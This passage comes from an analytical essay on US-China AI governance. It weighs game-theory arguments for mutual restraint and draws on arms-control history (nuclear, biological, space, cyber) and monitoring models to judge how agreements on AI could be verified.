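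Supporters of small steps can point to some progress. A commentator in Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026) thinks the talks went further this year than expected. The next few months will give better evidence. If the dialogue lapses after a round or two, as it did after Geneva, or if one government hides a serious incident that the other then discovers for itself, the apparent progress was not real. Regular meetings alone would not prove the dialogue useful, since the five recognized nuclear powers have also met for years without tangible results on arms control.

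### Restraint as self-interest

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, make the stronger claim that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. The earlier worked example can show when this would be true. Suppose two equal rivals agree to share a prize worth 10, and a state caught cheating ends up in an open race at even odds.

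| Chance of disaster | Keep the agreement | Cheat without being caught | Open race after being caught | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 8 | 3.5 | More than 67% |
| 20% | 5 | 6 | 2 | More than 25% |
| 30% | 5 | 4 | 0.5 | None |

A modest rise in the perceived danger greatly reduces the verification an agreement needs. If the perceived danger is 10%, each side must catch two out of three cheats, which would probably take intrusive inspection. If it is 20%, catching one in four is enough, and intelligence agencies might manage that without help from the other side.

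Even at 30%, each state holds back only if it expects the other to do so. Wagman's central point in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) is that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not depend on trust.

The two countries are also unequal, and a bargain has to offer something to the one that is behind. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. In terms of the worked example, such a threat lowers what the weaker side expects from racing, so it will settle for less. But the threat may weaken with use. Bessent says that China has ordered few of the chips it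 is allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own supply, though he thinks it is many years behind.

The current race is consistent with Martin and Kelly's argument, because the argument describes what states should do, and neither government has publicly put the chance of disaster as high as 20% or found a good way to catch cheating. Strong evidence that advanced AI is unlikely to cause a disaster would weaken the argument, because racing would then be worthwhile. Evidence that even good monitoring misses most cheating would also weaken it. If both governments came to believe that the danger was high, could monitor each other reliably and raced anyway, restraint might still be rational, but the argument would be a poor guide to what governments do.

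### The fear of handing China the lead

David Sacks and others in the Trump administration argue that a slowdown would give China the lead. Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and according to the German Marshall Fund article, he regards his own leadership and regulatory powers as enough protection against the risks. On this view, it may not matter whether the time for agreement has passed, because American superiority is the main safeguard.

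The argument against a pause is strong if the United States would pause alone, because Chinese companies could keep working and Washington could not stop them. It is much weaker if the pause binds both countries, since freezing development would preserve whatever lead the Americans have. Salib expects China to resist such a deal for this reason. The administration's best reply is that China would cheat, which is an argument about verification. Gan's model supports part of that reply, because in it a country that cheats can catch up faster the longer a pause lasts, as computing power grows.

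A country can try to stay ahead in AI and still discuss the risks with its rival. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Biden's national security adviser describes working hard to keep the American lead, but says it would be "deeply irresponsible" for the two countries to race without talking about the risks.

If American companies slowed down and their lead over Chinese companies stayed the same or grew, that would count against Sacks's view. This could happen if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American models, as some of their American accusers say, because slower American progress would leave them less to copy. If Chinese companies closed the gap while American ones held back, that would be good evidence for his view. Anthropic's delay cannot settle the question because it covers one stage of one company's work and may last only six weeks.

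## What the cases have in common and where they differ

| Case | First military programme | First safety institution | First binding international rule | Could others check it? | What it limited | Did anyone break it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1939 | 1954, American reactor regulation | 1963, Partial Test Ban Treaty | Yes, from abroad | Tests in the air, under water and in space | None of its three sponsors |
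| Outer space | 1955 | 1963, the same treaty | 1963 for tests, 1967 for weapons in orbit | Largely, by satellite and radar | Nuclear explosions, then weapons of mass destruction in orbit | No proven case |
| Biological weapons | About 1915 | 1925, Geneva Protocol | 1925 for use, 1972 for possession | No | Use in war, then all such weapons | Yes, the Soviet Union broke the 1972 ban |
| Recombinant DNA | 1974 or earlier | 1972 for weapons, 1976 for laboratories | 1972, Biological Weapons Convention | No | Engineered weapons, but not civilian research | Yes, the Soviet Union |
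| Bombs from balloons | 1794 | 1899, the Hague declaration | 1899 | Yes, in use | Dropping explosives from the air | It lapsed, and its renewal did not bind the main air powers |
| Environmental weapons | 1947 | 1977, the convention itself | 1977 | Partly | Hostile uses with widespread, lasting or severe effects | No known case |
| Blinding lasers | About 1960 | 1995, the protocol itself | 1995 | Only after use | Use and transfer of lasers designed to blind | No known case |
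| Cyber operations | Secret, but no later than 2006 | 1988, the first emergency team | 2001, Budapest Convention | Partly, through police work | Crime, but not states' own operations | State attacks fall outside it |
| AI | 1960s, or 2017 for the current kind | 2023, British and American institutes | None between rivals; EU law from 2024 | The European Commission can test models | Risks from civilian models | Too early to tell |

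Military work came before the first binding rule in almost every case. Recombinant DNA may be an exception, because the Soviet programme that used it may have started after the 1972 treaty. Cyber operations are only formally an exception, because the 2001 treaty does not cover what states themselves do.

### Testing the three versions

Safety institutions do not have to exist before a technology becomes a security matter. If they did, the last column would contain little except violations, but four of the rules have held. A defender of the opposite view could answer that those four required very little, but the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required a lot. In 1987, four decades into the nuclear race, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Both had already deployed these missiles,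 and each let the other's inspectors watch their destruction. The treaty lasted until 2019.

Five of the rules came before any army had widely deployed the weapon: those on balloon bombs, bombs in orbit, engineered germs, environmental weapons and blinding lasers. Two failed, and the three that held covered weapons that armies had little use for, so we can't use the table to separate the effect of good timing from that of weak demand. The comparison between lasers and landmines is better evidence that timing matters, though it is only one pair.

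How long a treaty lasts seems to depend more on what its members give up than on when they agreed to it. The Antarctic Treaty (67 years old), the test ban (63) and the Outer Space Treaty (59) prohibited activities that the superpowers could do without. The treaties that limited weapons they valued ended sooner: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after about 30 years, the INF Treaty after 31 and New START after 15. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted since 1970 and limits a weapon that states value highly, but it mostly restricts countries other than the superpowers.

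### What inspectors see besides weapons

Rivals seldom agree to limit their arms, even though they should prefer a deal to an expensive race that leaves them in the same position. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that the world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016, mostly without any agreed limits. They argue that deals are rare because inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating may also see how to defeat the country they are inspecting. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

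In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other may watch it. A deal has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, and it must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather attack or build up its own forces. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the first requirement is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches one that has not yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves the two sides together, G is what a cheat gains by succeeding instead of being punished, and k is the cost of trying.

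With the invented values S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, monitoring must catch at least 22% of attempts if a secret programme has a 10% chance of success per period, and about 63% if the chance is 20%. Suppose that any monitoring good enough to catch half of all attempts would also show the watcher where to strike. Monitoring that catches between 22% and 50% of attempts can still control the programme with a 10% chance, but no level of monitoring works for the one with a 20% chance. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring did not reveal targets, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

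The great powers' record between the world wars fits this pattern. They limited battleships, which take years to build and which spies could easily count, but never agreed on limits for armies or aircraft. Those limits would have needed inspectors, whom France insisted on so that it could watch Germany. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were, and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

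The consequences were worst in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors searched the country for banned weapons programmes, which Iraq had suspended by 1996. But the office responsible for hiding those programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. Saddam obstructed visits to that office and to his palaces. Senior American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

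The INF negotiators found a way to check compliance while protecting weapons secrets. American officials first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one Soviet missile plant, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

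This theory also explains much of what people usually attribute to weak demand. If armies gain little from a weapon, G is small and a ban can survive with hardly any monitoring, as the laser ban has. Soviet leaders apparently expected to gain a lot from biological weapons, and other states had almost no chance of catching them, so the model predicts that they would cheat. Cyber weapons are an extreme case because an inspector who sees one can often make it useless.

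The evidence comes largely from officials explaining why they refused inspectors, which is a weakness because "security" is a convenient reason to give. By the mid-1980s Soviet political leaders had decided that their own generals' objections to inspection were mostly meant to hide waste and incompetence. American objections in 2001 to inspections of biological laboratories may also have reflected a mix of real secrets and ordinary reluctance.

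Coe and Vaynman name three things that ease the problem: a neutral inspector whom both sides trust, better ways of watching from a distance, and societies open enough that inspectors learn little new. The first failed in Iraq. They think the second explains many Cold War agreements, because satellites let each side count the other's missiles without visiting.

### Weapons that look civilian

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two scales to explain why some technologies are much harder to monitor than others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people build it, where they deploy it and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. An inspector checking a widely used technology is likely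 to learn secrets unrelated to the treaty.

They rated 24 military technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. Control is easiest when military uses are obvious and the technology has few uses. If military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart but the technology has few uses, states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them, as they do at nuclear plants. If the uses are easy to tell apart but the technology is widespread, states watch from outside or restrict where inspectors go. Widespread technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart fall into the study's "dead zone", where any inspection good enough to work reveals too much.

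The table applies their scales to the cases. They did not rate environmental weapons, so that row follows their criteria only.

| Case | Easy to tell military from civilian use? | Widespread? | Where the placing is open to dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | No | No | The 1946 plan would have made any private mine or plutonium reactor an obvious violation |
| Space until about 1970 | Yes | No | Soviet missiles and space launchers shared boosters and launch sites |
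| Space since then | No | Yes | Orbiting nuclear weapons are still a narrow use |
| Biotechnology since 1953, including recombinant DNA | No | Yes | Few military units have ever used germs |
| Bombing from the air | Yes | Yes | Airliners could once be turned into bombers |
| Environmental weapons | No | No | Civilian cloud seeding is fairly common in some countries |
| Lasers | Yes | Yes | A rangefinder can also blind |
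| Cyber operations | No | Yes | Little dispute |
| AI | No | Yes | Chips and data centres are easier to see than software |

The rating for biotechnology matters most. Vaynman and Volpe put it in the dead zone and treat the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, as an exception that supports their theory. Yet they class chemical weapons as a narrow technology because only specialized units use them, even though the chemical industry is widespread, and they describe biological weapons in almost the same words. If biotechnology belongs in the same category as chemistry, inspections should have been possible, as they are under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The failure of the 2001 talks on biological weapons inspections would then be due more to politics than to the nature of the technology.

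Aircraft raise a similar problem. They appear among the technologies whose military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart, but the interwar officials whom Coe and Vaynman quote saw little difference between civil and military aviation. The period may explain the disagreement, since an airliner from 1930 made a better bomber than one from 1990 would.

The two theories, which share an author, also differ on why talks on freezing the number of long-range missiles failed in 1964 but similar talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the Soviets' move of their missiles from open launch pads, much like those for space rockets, into underground silos. American intelligence had already found the main Soviet space launch facilities by 1962, which favours the second explanation. But silos are useful evidence only if the other side can photograph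 them, so both changes probably mattered.

The theory fits cyber operations and space weapons well. In the anti-satellite talks that began in 1978, for example, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, because a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one. But the study's 24 technologies do not include AI, because it left out anything that only improves other weapons. Its conclusion that controls on military AI face insurmountable obstacles is therefore a forecast that extends the pattern to a new case.

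### Demand, numbers and fright

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) list more than 40 attempts to control weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the cluster bomb treaty of 2008. They argue that success depends on how desirable and how feasible limits are. Desirability depends on how horrible a weapon seems compared with its military value. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armies can obey it, whether others can check that they do, and how many states must agree.

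The cases here mostly support the view that military value is the most important influence on whether states want limits, but it does not explain everything. Poison gas forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which is a real advantage, yet armies have mostly refrained from using it. Germany killed huge numbers of people with gas in the Second World War but never used it against a country that could retaliate with gas. The explanation also risks being circular. If historians treat the fact that armies gave up a weapon as proof that they never wanted it, weak demand will explain every successful limit. The case of orbital bombs avoids this problem because American officials called them a poor weapon years before the treaty.

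What leaders expect from a weapon can matter more than what it can do. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even AI able to do most human work would not let a country safely attack a rival with nuclear weapons. If leaders believed him, they would see less to gain from winning an AI race and would find it easier to reach a bargain. Karl Mueller warns in the same volume that a state might attack because it wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain such an advantage.

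Fewer parties usually make agreement easier. Japan's rulers kept gun production very low for about 250 years after 1607, when the government ordered all gunsmiths to move to one city and then became almost their only customer. It had no armed rival until American warships arrived in 1853. An agreement between two rivals is harder to reach than a decision by one government, but easier than an agreement among a hundred. According to Scharre and Lamberth, the limits on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles worked during the Cold War and collapsed once other powers mattered. But having few parties does not guarantee that an agreement will hold. One of the three governments that sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention broke it, while the laser ban has held among many more.

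The number of parties also affects whom a rule is meant to restrain. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) sees Cold War arms control partly as a way for the superpowers to contain challenges to their joint dominance. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) adds that governments have sought disarmament, stability and advantage at once, and that the Nixon administration combined all three in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Some agreements succeeded because they suited powerful states, so their success is a poor guide to what a weaker rival will sign.

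A frightening event helped in some cases but was neither necessary nor enough. Radioactive fallout, Starfish Prime and the Cuban missile crisis preceded the test ban, but no comparable disaster preceded the laser protocol or the 1972 ban on biological weapons. Hiroshima led to a UN commission that could only make proposals, and NotPetya led to sanctions but no treaty. Such events seem to help most when a limited remedy is already available and rivals can check that it is being followed, which supports Wilkinson and colleagues' argument that governments need something to build on when a crisis comes.

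Of the four explanations, the ability to check compliance safely and the strength of military demand matter most. Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that they should be considered together, because the more a state would gain by cheating, the better the monitoring has to be. Numbers and frightening events mainly affect how hard it is to reach a deal that already makes sense given those two factors.

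### Comparisons between AI and arms control

Scharre and Lamberth think that a ban on all military AI would be about as practical as a ban on industrial technology in the 1890s, but that states could limit particular uses. They describe four ways to check:

- Inspectors could examine software, though its owner could change it as soon as they left.
- States could limit what outsiders can see. They might ban all small armed drones, for instance, whether or not the drones use AI.
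- They could agree on how machines behave in public, such as how uncrewed ships act near other vessels.
- They could restrict advanced chips or very large computing facilities.

Vaynman and Volpe also suggest controlling behaviour when nobody can safely inspect the technology. But in the cases Scharre and Lamberth record, rules that allowed submarines and bombers but restricted how militaries used them broke down in war, while complete bans did better. Rules about behaviour may still suit peacetime acts that everyone can see, such as destroying a satellite in a test. They have done little against cyber attacks, which governments can deny.

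In a chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose getting AI out of the dead zone through an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. The cartel would enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing markets. The proposal addresses the right problem, but armed forces now buy much the same models as everyone else, and separating military from civilian models would cost money and slow work down. A state could also cheat by running military work on a system marked as civilian.

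In 2019, Matthijs Maas drew three lessons from nuclear history: shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon, organized groups of experts can get arms control started, and complex military AI will have accidents that "meaningful human control" cannot reliably prevent. The second lesson is encouraging, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes it up in its title. If the third is right, the American and Chinese promises to keep humans involved in military decisions will not reliably prevent accidents.

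*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI, including Maas's. It concludes that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not alike. Nuclear history can supply concepts such as deterrence, and it can make ambitious proposals easier to discuss because governments once considered similar ones. It can also show what is unlikely to work. For example, many of the works reject a copy of the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI because software is harder to track than uranium.

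Baker is more hopeful. He argues that checking AI agreements could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if the rules deal with chips and researchers develop the technical methods in advance. This is a good case for modest early action. Researchers can design a sensor before governments agree on a treaty, and the INF negotiators needed a sensor before they could finish their treaty.

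The review also warns that nuclear history is a single case that nobody can rerun with different choices, and that the surviving record may be biased. Its own sample is skewed too, because it included only works that draw lessons from nuclear history and make recommendations for AI. A scholar who studied the comparison and found it useless would probably not appear. So although the review is a good guide to how people use the analogy, it is weak evidence about whether they should use it.

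### Few cases, chosen after the fact

The nine cases are too few for statistical analysis, and they are not independent. American and Soviet negotiators shaped most of the rules made between 1963 and 1977, and each agreement made the next one easier. Counting these agreements as separate successes exaggerates how often rivals cooperate.

The cases are also famous, and the people who picked them already knew how they ended. Asilomar is well known partly because the biologists' rules seem to have worked, and the Baruch Plan partly because it failed at the start of a long arms race. Fewer historians study undramatic agreements that did moderate good.

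Small changes in dating can change whether a safety institution counts as early or late. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention came after the Soviet decision to use genetic engineering for weapons, which Zilinskas dates to around 1969, but before the 1974 order that created Biopreparat. Whether an institution succeeded is just as uncertain. Scharre and Lamberth rate the convention "generally successful, with some exceptions", because most members have kept to it. But the main exception was the largest biological weapons programme in history, so it is at least as reasonable to say the treaty failed during its first twenty years.

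The hardest gap to fill is the technologies that never became dangerous. Some may have been harmless all along, so rules for them would have been wasted effort. Others may have stayed harmless because a few people agreed early to leave them alone, perhaps without writing anything down. The United States and the Soviet Union both held back from neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation, without a treaty. If nobody makes mirror bacteria, a historian in 2076 may be unable to tell whether the 2024 warning worked or the organism was too hard to build.
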